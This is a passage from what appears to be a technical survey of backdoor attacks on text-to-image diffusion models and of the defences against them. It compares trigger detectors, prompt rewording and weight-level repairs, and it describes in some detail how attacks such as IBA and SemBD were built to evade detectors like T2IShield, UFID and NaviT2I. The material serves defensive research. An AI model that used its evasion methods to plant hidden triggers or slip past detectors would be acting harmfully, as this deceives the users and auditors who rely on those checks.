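A defender can also reword every prompt without checking which ones contain triggers. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replaced look-alike letters with ordinary Latin ones, swapped words for synonyms or translations, and introduced small spelling changes. For example, a personalisation backdoor made the model draw a Chow Chow dog for "beautiful car", but the model drew a car when the prompt was misspelt as "beautful car".

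The researchers explain this by comparing the text vectors before and after the attack. The attack moved "beautiful car" close to "chow chow", while leaving similar phrases, such as "beautiful automobile", where they were. Rewording therefore replaces the corrupted phrase with one that still has roughly its original meaning.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, rewording the prompt reduced the success rate of Rickrolling and personalisation backdoors from 100% to zero. VillanDiffusion's success rate fell less, from 99–100% to 28–30%. The method only needs access to the prompt, so it works with any model, and editing text takes far less compute than generating an image.

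These results may be optimistic because Chew and colleagues chose different settings for each attack. They replaced half of the words with others close in meaning for Rickrolling, but replaced every word, without requiring similar meanings, for VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings this way. Chew and colleagues leave the search for a single setting to later work.

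It is also unclear how well the reworded prompts gave users what they asked for. FID improved in every test, from 41.4 to 31.3 for Rickrolling, but it doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt. Replacing letters could be a particular problem for people who write in other alphabets, since a rule that replaces a Cyrillic "o" in an English prompt would corrupt a Russian one.

*PEPPER* (2025) reports that replacing words with synonyms often fails to stop backdoors, whereas long, detailed prompts weaken them. It therefore adds unobtrusive details to the prompt and rewords it so that the meaning is further from the original but the picture should be similar. This should help most when the trigger also affects closely related words. But users lose some control, since they may have left those details out on purpose.

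### Refusing a prompt or rewording it

The table compares the methods. "Weights" means that the defender must be able to run the model and read its internal values.

| Method | Access needed | Added cost per image | Tested on | Main result | Triggers it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Weights | Under 0.3%, plus about 39 s to locate a trigger | Two attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | F1 of 88.9% for detection and 86.4% for location | Those that change one object, a patch or the style |
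| Dynamic Attention Analysis | Weights | 0.3–0.4 s | Five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of them also on two related models | Average AUROC of 0.88 | Those that leave early attention changes normal, such as BadT2I |
| GrainPS | Weights | Text calculations only | Four attacks of both types | Reported to beat earlier detectors on both types | Those that leave object words' meanings intact |
| UFID | Prompts and images | About three extra images | Three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average AUROC of 0.89 | Those with varied target images |
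| NaviT2I | Weights | About 1.2 s | Eight backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, two on version 3.5 | Average AUROC of 0.96 on version 1.4 | Those spread over a sentence |
| Textual perturbation | Prompts | Text editing only | Three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Attack success cut to 0–30% | Those that survive rewording |

Published running times can be misleading. Zhai and colleagues report that NaviT2I takes 17% as long as T2IShield, but their figure for T2IShield includes the time taken to generate the image, which the user wants anyway. For a clean prompt, T2IShield adds a few hundredths of a second at most, while NaviT2I adds more than a second. NaviT2I saves time only when it rejects a prompt, because the model then doesn't generate the image.

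False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a public service. NaviT2I flags any prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean prompts' scores follow a normal distribution, it will wrongly flag about 11.5% of them. These false alarms may explain why its accuracy on one Rickrolling backdoor was only 91.2% despite an AUROC of 0.999. A higher threshold would probably remove most of them without missing many Rickrolling triggers, but it would miss more EvilEdit triggers, whose scores overlap more with those of clean prompts.

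A service could reduce the harm from false alarms by rewording flagged prompts instead of refusing them. Customers whose innocent prompts were flagged would then get a slightly different picture. To stop a real attack, the service would have to both detect the trigger and disable it by rewording the prompt. Chew and colleagues' results suggest that rewording would still let VillanDiffusion succeed in nearly 30% of cases, even if the detector caught every trigger.

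## Do trigger detectors survive attackers who plan for them?

Most of the backdoors in those tests are older than the detectors, so the results are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against attackers who plan for them. Two groups have built backdoors to evade particular detectors, and two newer detectors reportedly catch what the older ones miss.

### A backdoor that hides from T2IShield and UFID

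T2IShield detects attention maps that have become alike, and UFID detects images that barely change when the prompt does. The same four researchers who designed T2IShield then built an attack, IBA, to remove both signals (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, later retitled *Trigger without Trace*). Under IBA, the words of a triggered prompt keep distinct attention maps. Adding, deleting or moving a word usually restores the normal image, so the images UFID compares vary as much as they would for a clean prompt.

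The table shows what share of prompts each detector flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Prompts | Attack success | T2IShield, Frobenius | T2IShield, covariance | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts, clean model | – | 9.6% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.5% | 96.8% | 93.8% | 86.3% |
| Rickrolling | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| BadT2I | 65.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| EvilEdit | 75.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
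| IBA | 97.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

At least 97% of IBA's triggered prompts evaded each detector. EvilEdit was not designed to evade these detectors but did so nearly as often. However, it changes only one object and worked less often. IBA replaces the whole picture, and T2IShield and UFID had been good at catching backdoors that do this.

The UFID figure is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 14.5% for what appears to be the same attack. Even 14.5% is no higher than UFID's false positive rate on clean prompts, so the detector fails whichever figure is correct.

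Zhang and colleagues' attack evaded T2IShield's Frobenius test and UFID because it was designed to. When they left out the part aimed at attention maps, the Frobenius test caught nearly all the triggered prompts, and UFID caught all of them when they left out the part aimed at it.

Planting the hidden backdoor took only about 22 minutes, compared with under two for Rickrolling, and image quality on ordinary captions fell only slightly, with FID rising from 19.1 to 20.8. The bigger drawback for the attacker is that real users almost never write sentences with the structure that triggers the backdoor, so the attacker has to get people to copy ready-made prompts.

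Rewording should work well against such a fragile trigger, but its success depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues applied the textual perturbation defence at a setting that can replace every word, and IBA still succeeded 35.5% of the time, probably because swapping words one for one leaves much of the sentence structure intact. The same setting also badly degraded results for prompts without the trigger, whose CLIP score fell from 23.4 to 13.3. Small edits easily disabled the trigger, so a gentler rewording that changes the word order might stop more attacks and do less harm to ordinary prompts.

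### When the trigger is a meaning

Rewording the prompt is much less promising against SemBD, a backdoor attack introduced in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The backdoor is triggered by a combination of ideas, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however the user phrases it. The model might then draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 100 held-out test paraphrases triggered the backdoor.

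No single word is the trigger, so attention no longer concentrates on one token. NaviT2I also loses the signal it relies on, a single word with an unusually large effect. The last column of the table gives accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Triggered prompts flagged | Clean prompts flagged on a clean model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
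| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% | 39.5% |
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 25.8% | 11.4% | 57.0% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 2.0% | 5.4% | 48.5% |

Only the Frobenius test did noticeably better than chance, and its detection rate ranged from 12% to 36% when the researchers planted the backdoor again with six different random seeds.

Accuracy is the more useful measure here, because a detector can flag most triggered prompts simply by flagging nearly everything. Chen and colleagues also ran IBA through NaviT2I and describe it as highly detectable, since NaviT2I flagged 83% of the triggered prompts. But its accuracy was only 49.5%. On a balanced test, the false positive rate $F$ follows from the recall $R$ and the accuracy $A$:

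$$F=1+R-2A=1+0.83-0.99=0.84$$

If both figures come from comparable tests, NaviT2I flagged about 84% of the clean prompts as well.

Their version of IBA also seems to have been a poor copy. It succeeded 66.2% of the time, compared with 97.5% in the original paper, and its FID on ordinary captions was 48.7. Zhang and colleagues got FID scores of 51 and 60 when they chose bad settings for their own attack. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which backdoor is harder to detect.

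SemBD does little harm to ordinary pictures. FID was slightly better than the clean model's (23.8 against 24.5), and the CLIP score for clean prompts fell from 26.4 to 25.3. The main drawback for the attacker is that prompts containing only part of the trigger's meaning sometimes activate the backdoor too, which gives ordinary users a chance to notice that something is wrong. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this happened with 17.8% of prompts that left out the place and 14.5% of those that left out the action. On SDXL, it happened with 37.8% of prompts that didn't mention the cat.

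The attacker also has less choice about what the model draws. When SemBD's target picture showed one thing instead of several, T2IShield's two tests flagged 100% and 98% of the triggered prompts. The tests also raised many false alarms, but SemBD clearly hadn't removed the attention signal for simple targets.

### Changing the strength of attention

Both attacks hide signals that a defender reads while the model runs normally. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* proposes disturbing the model and measuring how it responds. Its detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

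$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring word. The table shows the weight of the stronger word in a made-up example where an image region attends to only two words.

| Scores of the two words | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ (normal) | $\lambda=7$ |
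|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The first region changes most when attention weakens, and the second when it strengthens. SET therefore does both, scaling attention by factors from 0.2 to 20. It measures how far the output of selected attention layers moves during the first five denoising steps, and uses 1,000 clean prompts to learn which responses are normal. It then flags any prompt whose response falls outside the normal range, so the defender needs no examples of an attack.

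A theorem in the paper shows that, for factors close to 1, the average movement is roughly $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$. If $\Gamma$ differs between clean and triggered prompts, so does the average movement. But the theorem assumes that $\Gamma$ differs, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor for which the two values match. SET also uses factors far from 1, where the paper acknowledges that the formula may not be accurate.

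On IBA, SET ranked prompts better than any of the older detectors:

| Detector | AUROC on IBA | Accuracy on IBA |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 0.409 | 40.1% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 0.055 | 49.2% |
| UFID | 0.137 | 50.0% |
| NaviT2I | 0.549 | 52.1% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, second version | 0.783 | 48.6% |
| SET | 0.929 | 64.9% |

An accuracy of 64.9% is low for such a high AUROC. SET could be missing 70% of triggered prompts with no false alarms, flagging 70% of clean prompts while catching every trigger, or making some mix of the two errors. Its scores still separate triggered prompts from clean ones, but the boundary it learned from clean prompts is in the wrong place for this attack.

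The covariance test's AUROC of 0.055 means that it nearly always rated triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its verdicts would give 0.945, slightly better than SET. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, as the test flagged 0.5% of IBA's prompts but 6.3% of clean ones. IBA may disguise its prompts too heavily, so a defender could catch them by also flagging prompts that look too normal. That would cause more false alarms, and an attacker who learned of it could weaken the disguise.

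In all of these results, the detectors might be reacting to sentence structure and not to the backdoor. The clean prompts came from MS-COCO, a collection of ordinary photo captions, whereas IBA's triggered prompts all share a rare structure. Running the same sentences through a clean model would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The results also conflict with Dynamic Attention Analysis, which reports much higher AUROCs on IBA for both its own method and the Frobenius test.

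SET's AUROC averaged 0.951 over five attacks, compared with 0.860 for the best older method, but this depended on its settings. With 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the AUROC fell to 0.618, and with 1,200 it fell to 0.445, which is worse than guessing. Examining different denoising steps lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.68. A defender who has only clean prompts can't tell which settings will work against an unknown backdoor, so SET may do much worse in practice than in the paper.

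### Learning how clean generation unfolds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, also learn only from clean prompts, but they follow the whole process of generation. At each denoising step, their detector, NDDL, computes a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$, that describe the attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise. These record, for example, how concentrated the attention is and how much the latent has just changed. A small network learns to predict the next list from the current one. For a new prompt, the prediction error is

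$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r_{t+1}$ is the prediction. NDDL averages the error over short windows, normally of five steps, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. If a backdoor disturbs only one window out of three, the averages might be 1.0, 3.0 and 1.1. The overall mean of 1.7 would partly hide the disturbance, but the maximum of 3.0 shows it clearly.

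In tests on BadT2I, combining the three sources raised AUROC from about 0.6 with any one of them to 0.992. An attacker would presumably have to make all three look normal at once, which should be harder than disguising attention alone.

Li and colleagues report these results, with AUROC ranges covering the different attacks and recovery ranges covering different kinds of trigger:

| Model | Attacks | NDDL's AUROC | Best rival's AUROC | Prompts with the exact trigger found |
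|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 0.970–0.992 | 0.896–0.994 | 89–99% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 5 | 0.970–0.990 | 0.831–0.991 | 84–98% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1 | 0.927 | 0.825 | 87.5% |
| PixArt-α | 1 | 0.917 | 0.870 | 87.1% |

To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and measures how far the score drops. It uses the median drop so that one unlucky replacement doesn't skew the result. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with the trigger sentence "I like this photo". The figures for NaviT2I were 96.8% and 81.5%.

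The search would be slow on a busy service, because a ten-word prompt with five replacements per word needs 50 more runs of the model. Detection itself also takes longer than with NaviT2I or SET, which use only the earliest steps of image generation. NDDL worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50, so it produces a result only after more than half of the steps are done.

Against IBA or SemBD, the search might have no correct word to find. Replacing almost any important word would break the sentence structure IBA relies on or remove part of the meaning SemBD relies on. Several innocent words could then look like triggers, even if NDDL correctly flagged the prompt.

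The AUROC figures may not be comparable with those in other papers. In every comparison of detectors, AUROC is within about two percentage points of accuracy, but a detector with 85% accuracy would normally have an AUROC above 0.9. The researchers may have calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of continuous scores, in which case it also adds little to the accuracy figure.

NaviT2I's results vary between papers, as UFID's do. Its AUROC on EvilEdit is 0.955 in Li and colleagues' tests but 0.708 in SET's, a gap larger than many of the improvements reported for new detectors.

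### Which detectors have faced a planned attack?

Designers can test a detector against adaptive attacks, which are built to evade it, before anyone relies on it. If they wait for someone else to publish such an attack, they may learn of the weakness too late.

| Detector | Attack planned with it in mind | Who built the attack | Triggered prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | IBA | T2IShield's designers, in a later paper | 0.5–3% |
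| T2IShield | SemBD | Another group | 2–26% |
| UFID | IBA | Another group | 0.8% or 14.5% |
| UFID | SemBD | Another group | 20% |
| NaviT2I | SemBD | Another group | 12% |
| SET | None in its paper | – | – |
| NDDL | None in its paper | – | – |

IBA comes closest to a proper adaptive test, because Zhang and colleagues trained it against the kind of attention statistics that T2IShield uses. SemBD is designed to avoid the signals that older detectors use, but it isn't trained against the detectors themselves. An attacker who added that training might lower its detection rates further.

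The introduction to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* mentions strong results in adaptive settings, but the experiments cover only five existing attacks. SET's AUROC of 0.929 against IBA shows only that an attack designed to evade T2IShield and UFID doesn't also evade the signal SET uses. There is less evidence on this point for NDDL, which Li and colleagues tested against neither IBA nor SemBD. Their five attacks include some from 2026, but none was designed to evade NDDL.

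An attacker who controls the weights can compute everything that SET and NDDL measure. Keeping the defender's clean prompts secret would hide the exact boundary, but the attacker could train a similar detector on other prompts and practise against that. NDDL's theory also leaves some room. If $\eta_t$ is the largest error the network makes on clean generation and $\delta_t$ is the backdoor's disturbance at step $t$, clean and triggered errors are guaranteed to differ only when

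$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert>2\eta_t.$$

A backdoor that stayed below this limit at every step might still change the picture, because small disturbances can accumulate.

It is less clear whether such a backdoor would still work reliably. Zhang and colleagues found that disguising IBA too strongly made it both less successful and less stealthy, and IBA had fewer signals to hide than this backdoor would. NDDL might therefore do well in an adaptive test.

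Nearly all of this evidence comes from old models. Zhang and colleagues and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* used only Stable Diffusion 1.4. Chen and colleagues' SemBD attack also worked on SDXL, with an average success rate of 99.8%, but they report detection results only for Stable Diffusion 1.5. NDDL's tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α are the only ones on newer transformer-based models, and they cover one attack per model. None of the four papers tests a detector on FLUX, or tests one against an attack designed to evade it on any model newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

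## Can a planted association be removed from a trained model?

A detector has to catch a trigger every time someone uses it, and none has yet proved reliable against an attacker who plans to evade detection. Removing the planted association from the model's weights would stop the trigger from working in any prompt.

### Going back to an older copy, or training on clean data

The simplest repair is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning. Shan and colleagues write that trainers have few alternatives once a model has learned from poisoned data. Going back removes the poison completely if the older copy is clean, but the trainer has to work out when the poison arrived and loses everything the model has learned since that copy was saved. Someone who downloaded a poisoned model may be able to return to the public base model, but would lose the features they downloaded it for.

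Further training on clean data keeps those features, but it can leave most of the poison's effect in place. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then continued training it on random clean pairs from LAION-5B. After 200,000 clean pairs, the model still failed to draw the poisoned concept 84% of the time, compared with less than 8% for clean models.

Random clean data probably helps so little because hardly any of it concerns the poisoned concept. For more than 92% of concepts, under 0.2% of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetic are relevant, even counting those that only mention a related word. For such a concept, 200,000 random pairs would include fewer than 400 relevant ones. In another experiment with a small model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed poison equal to about 2% of the clean pairs related to the concept. By that ratio, 500 poisoned pictures could overcome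 25,000 relevant clean ones.

The comparison is rough because the small model was trained on clean and poisoned pairs together, while Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on the extra clean pairs after the poisoned ones. But it suggests that a trainer who knows which concept is poisoned should collect clean pictures of that concept instead of more data in general.

### Steering the model away from a concept

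Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Researchers developed it mainly to remove nudity and artists' styles, but a defender can also use it on a trigger. Two methods from 2023, ESD and UCE, are still standard baselines in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Later methods that build on them include Receler, based on ESD, and MACE, based on UCE.

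ESD comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) and works like guidance in reverse. The defender makes two copies of the model, freezes one ($\theta^*$) and trains the other ($\theta$). The frozen copy predicts the noise in a latent twice, once with the concept $c$ as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is the concept's pull on the picture. ESD trains the other copy to move the opposite way, using the objective set out in *FlowErase-RL* (2026):

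$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)]\big)\rVert^2\right]$$

$\eta$ sets how strongly the model steers away from the erased concept. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one entry of the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The name adds 0.3, so with $\eta=1$ the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. After training, the name pushes the picture away from Van Gogh's style about as strongly as it used to pull the picture towards that style.

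The defender needs the concept's name but no training pictures. The original paper used $\eta=1$ and 1,000 training steps to erase an artist's style.

The ESD-x version of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits concepts that can appear without being named, such as nudity. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-x largely preserves other concepts, while ESD-u can damage them significantly. *CRCE* (2025) argues that ESD's objective takes no account of related concepts, so nothing in it protects Monet's style while the model unlearns Van Gogh's.

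### Solving for new weights in one step

UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), needs no training. Cross-attention computes its keys and values by multiplying each token's vector by a matrix $W$, and UCE calculates a new matrix directly. The defender lists the concepts to edit ($E$), the output $v_i^*$ that each should give instead, and the concepts to preserve ($P$). Usually $v_i^*$ is the old output for some harmless guide concept. UCE then finds the matrix that minimises

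$$L=\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2.$$

This is a least-squares problem, so setting its derivative to zero gives the answer:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The version in *Empty SPACE* (2026) has an extra term that helps to preserve other concepts and guarantees that the inverse exists.

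A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how the edit works. Suppose $W_{\text{old}}$ leaves every vector unchanged. The defender wants "Van Gogh" to give the same output as "painting", without changing the output for "painting".

| Word | Original output | After the edit | After an edit that also protects "sunflower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| painting | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
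| sunflower | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.30, 1.10) |

The first edit does exactly what the defender asked, but it also changes the output for "sunflower", which overlaps with "Van Gogh" and wasn't on the preservation list. If the defender adds "sunflower" to the list, no matrix can satisfy all three requests, so UCE computes a compromise. "Sunflower" regains half of what it lost in the first number, "painting" changes slightly, and a trace of "Van Gogh" remains. Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, which makes it much easier to satisfy all the requests, but the edit can still change the output for words that overlap with the erased one.

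UCE works on any model whose cross-attention uses linear projections like $W$, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

### Cutting the link between a trigger and its target

The defender can remove a backdoor by treating the trigger as the concept to edit and an empty prompt as the guide, which makes the trigger meaningless to the model. Wang and colleagues do this in the last step of T2IShield, after their search has located the trigger.

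UCE has been compared with ReFACT, a method that edits the text encoder instead of cross-attention. *ReFACT* (2023) changes one layer of the encoder so that one phrase gets a representation close to another's. In its main example, "The President of the United States" comes to mean Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump.

Wang and colleagues tested eight triggers for each of two attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 prompts per trigger. They measured attack success and how closely the repaired model's pictures resembled those from the same prompts without the trigger, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The averages are calculated from their figures for each trigger.

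| Attack | Measure | Before repair | After UCE | After ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Attack success | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | Similarity to clean pictures | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | Attack success | 99% | 41% | 1% |
| VillanDiffusion | Similarity to clean pictures | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

ReFACT did well on both attack success and how closely the pictures matched the user's request. UCE stopped every Rickrolling trigger, so it would have looked like a perfect repair if only attack success had been measured, but the pictures were hardly closer to what the user had asked for than before.

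Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE struggles because triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are hard to represent in cross-attention. This can't be the whole explanation, because three VillanDiffusion triggers still worked every time after UCE, and two of them were the ordinary words "coffee" and "kitty".

An edit takes about five seconds with UCE and about a minute with ReFACT. But the results apply only to triggers that the defender has already located correctly. Both measures also cover only prompts that contain the trigger, so they don't show whether the edits made images from other prompts worse. Wang and colleagues didn't test the repair against an attacker who expected it.

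A different group, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, tried the same two editors on four other backdoors and found both of them lacking. ReFACT removed a one-token trigger but did much less against longer ones, and average attack success fell only from 85% to 49%. UCE brought the average down to 23% but ruined ordinary pictures, raising FID on clean prompts from 43 to 90. (FID here measures the distance from a clean model's pictures, not from real photographs.)

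Editing a model so that it treats a triggered prompt as an empty one can remove the backdoor, but it also removes the prompt's ordinary meaning. In a test with EvilEdit, the backdoor made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. UCE cut the attack's success rate to under 1%, but it did so by making "beautiful dog" mean nothing, so the user still didn't get a dog. It would be better to match the triggered prompt to the same prompt without the trigger, in this case "dog".

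### Letting the model correct itself

*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a backdoored model using its own output, since the model still draws normally without the trigger. The method, SKD-CAG, gives a clean prompt to one copy of the model, the teacher, and the same prompt with the trigger added to another copy, the student. It then trains the student to match the teacher.

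The student has to match the teacher's noise prediction $P$ and its cross-attention maps $M$:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\text{mean}\big[(P_{\text{teacher}}-P_{\text{student}})^2\big]+\alpha\,\text{mean}\big[(M_{\text{teacher}}-M_{\text{student}})^2\big]$$

The clean prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it. The researchers tried three substitutes for the missing map. Random noise scatters the trigger's attention over the picture, and a black image suppresses that attention. The third substitute was the attention map of a random word.

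The method was tested on two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one that adds a patch to the corner of the picture and one that turns the picture black and white. People judged the results for 100 prompts containing the trigger. CLIP-IQA is an automatic score for how good a picture looks, and higher is better.

| Repair | Patch removed | Quality | Style removed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
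| None | – | 0.650 | – | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning on clean pictures with the trigger in their captions | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| ESD | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Matching noise predictions only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues' main results, 100% and 93%, come from different versions of the method. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to pick one, and the black image looks like the safer choice. Most of the benefit comes from matching the noise predictions. With the better choice for each backdoor, attention guidance adds only three percentage points, or three pictures out of 100. Training on attention alone ($\alpha=1$) removed none of the poison.

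ESD did badly because it changed and blurred the whole picture, not just the patch. Training for longer did not reliably help. Removal was 9% after 200 rounds, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600.

Fine-tuning on clean pictures worked far better here than in the Nightshade experiment, presumably because every caption contained the trigger. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues consider this approach impractical because a defender rarely has the original clean pictures. That seems too pessimistic, since any public collection of captioned photographs might work if the defender added the trigger to the captions.

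None of the SKD-CAG versions lowered the CLIP-IQA quality score for the patch backdoor or the style backdoor. But CLIP-IQA doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt, so that match could get worse without lowering the score.

The defender has to know at least part of the trigger. In the patch experiment, where the full trigger was "New Trigger", the method still removed the patch 99% of the time when the defender knew only "New" and 95% when the defender knew only "Trigger". The method wouldn't help against IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure, or SemBD, whose trigger is a combination of ideas, because there is no word to remove. If the trigger is a useful word such as "latte", the method may also teach the model to ignore it, so that users who ask for a latte don't get one. The paper reports no test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

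Self-correction also depends on the model still drawing properly without the trigger. Nightshade corrupts the word "dog" itself, so there is no clean version of the prompt to copy. Related words such as "puppy" are poor substitutes because the damage spreads to them. Erasing "dog" would leave the model unable to draw dogs, which is what the attacker wants.

### A repair that doesn't need the trigger

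Backdoor Sentinel starts from a suspicious prompt and doesn't try to find out which part of it is the trigger. Its detector measures how much the predicted noise changes from one step of image generation to the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. With clean prompts the predictions change smoothly, but a trigger causes sudden jumps at certain steps, as the model leaves its normal path for the attacker's. From 500 clean prompts, the defender calculates the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step, and flags any prompt that exceeds

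$$\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

at any of the steps it checks, which are roughly the first 60%. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. A fixed multiplier would either raise too many false alarms at the stable steps or miss triggers at the variable ones.

The detector needs a record of the model's predicted noise but not access to its weights, so an outside auditor could run it on logs that a company supplies. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for NaviT2I. It was weakest on EvilEdit and a personalisation backdoor, at 74% and 75%.

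For the repair, a language model expands one flagged prompt into 100 longer ones, each containing the original wording unchanged. This keeps the trigger intact, whatever it is. The backdoored model and a clean reference model both draw a picture for each prompt. The defender then fine-tunes the backdoored model with the loss

$$L=\lVert\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t})-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lambda\cos\big(\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t}),\,\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison},t})\big),$$

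where $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{poison},t}$ are noisy versions of the clean and backdoored pictures, and every prediction uses the prompt with the trigger. The first term is ordinary training on the clean picture. The second pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart, to disrupt the route to the attacker's target. Training covers only the part of image generation where the detector found jumps, and takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

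The table shows results before and after the repair. FID is for prompts without the trigger.

| Backdoor | Success, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID | Success, SDXL | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% → 0% | 39.3 → 43.5 | 100% → 0% | 58.5 → 64.9 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% → 0% | 41.2 → 46.6 | 100% → 0% | 63.6 → 65.2 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% → 4% | 36.3 → 44.4 | 65.1% → 5.5% | 58.8 → 62.3 |
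| Personalisation | 92.9% → 2% | 54.8 → 35.1 | 98.6% → 2.5% | 61.0 → 61.0 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, average attack success fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. Both parts of the design mattered. Average success was 39% without the second term of the loss, and 30% when the same amount of training covered every step of image generation. Repeating the trigger up to five times in one prompt reactivated the one-token backdoor in about 0.1% of cases.

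The loss of quality is harder to judge. FID measures how close the repaired model's pictures are to those of a clean reference model. Average FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, but it rose by four to eight points for three backdoors and fell by almost 20 for the fourth. FID may also understate the damage, because the reference model is Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself. A repair that made a customised model more like plain Stable Diffusion would score well even if it destroyed the customisation.

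Wang, Gu and colleagues checked three art styles after one repair. The share of pictures in the requested style fell from 94% to 90% for Van Gogh, from 82% to 80% for Picasso and from 64% to 61% for ukiyo-e prints. These small drops are reassuring, but the original Stable Diffusion could presumably already produce those styles, so the test doesn't show what happens to anything a company has added.

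The defender doesn't have to know the trigger, but needs at least one flagged prompt that contains it and a reference model without the same backdoor. Because one such prompt is enough, the repair could succeed even if the detector misses many triggers. False alarms cause more trouble, since the defender could end up fine-tuning the model on a prompt that contains no trigger. Comparing the two models' images by eye before fine-tuning would avoid most of these mistakes.

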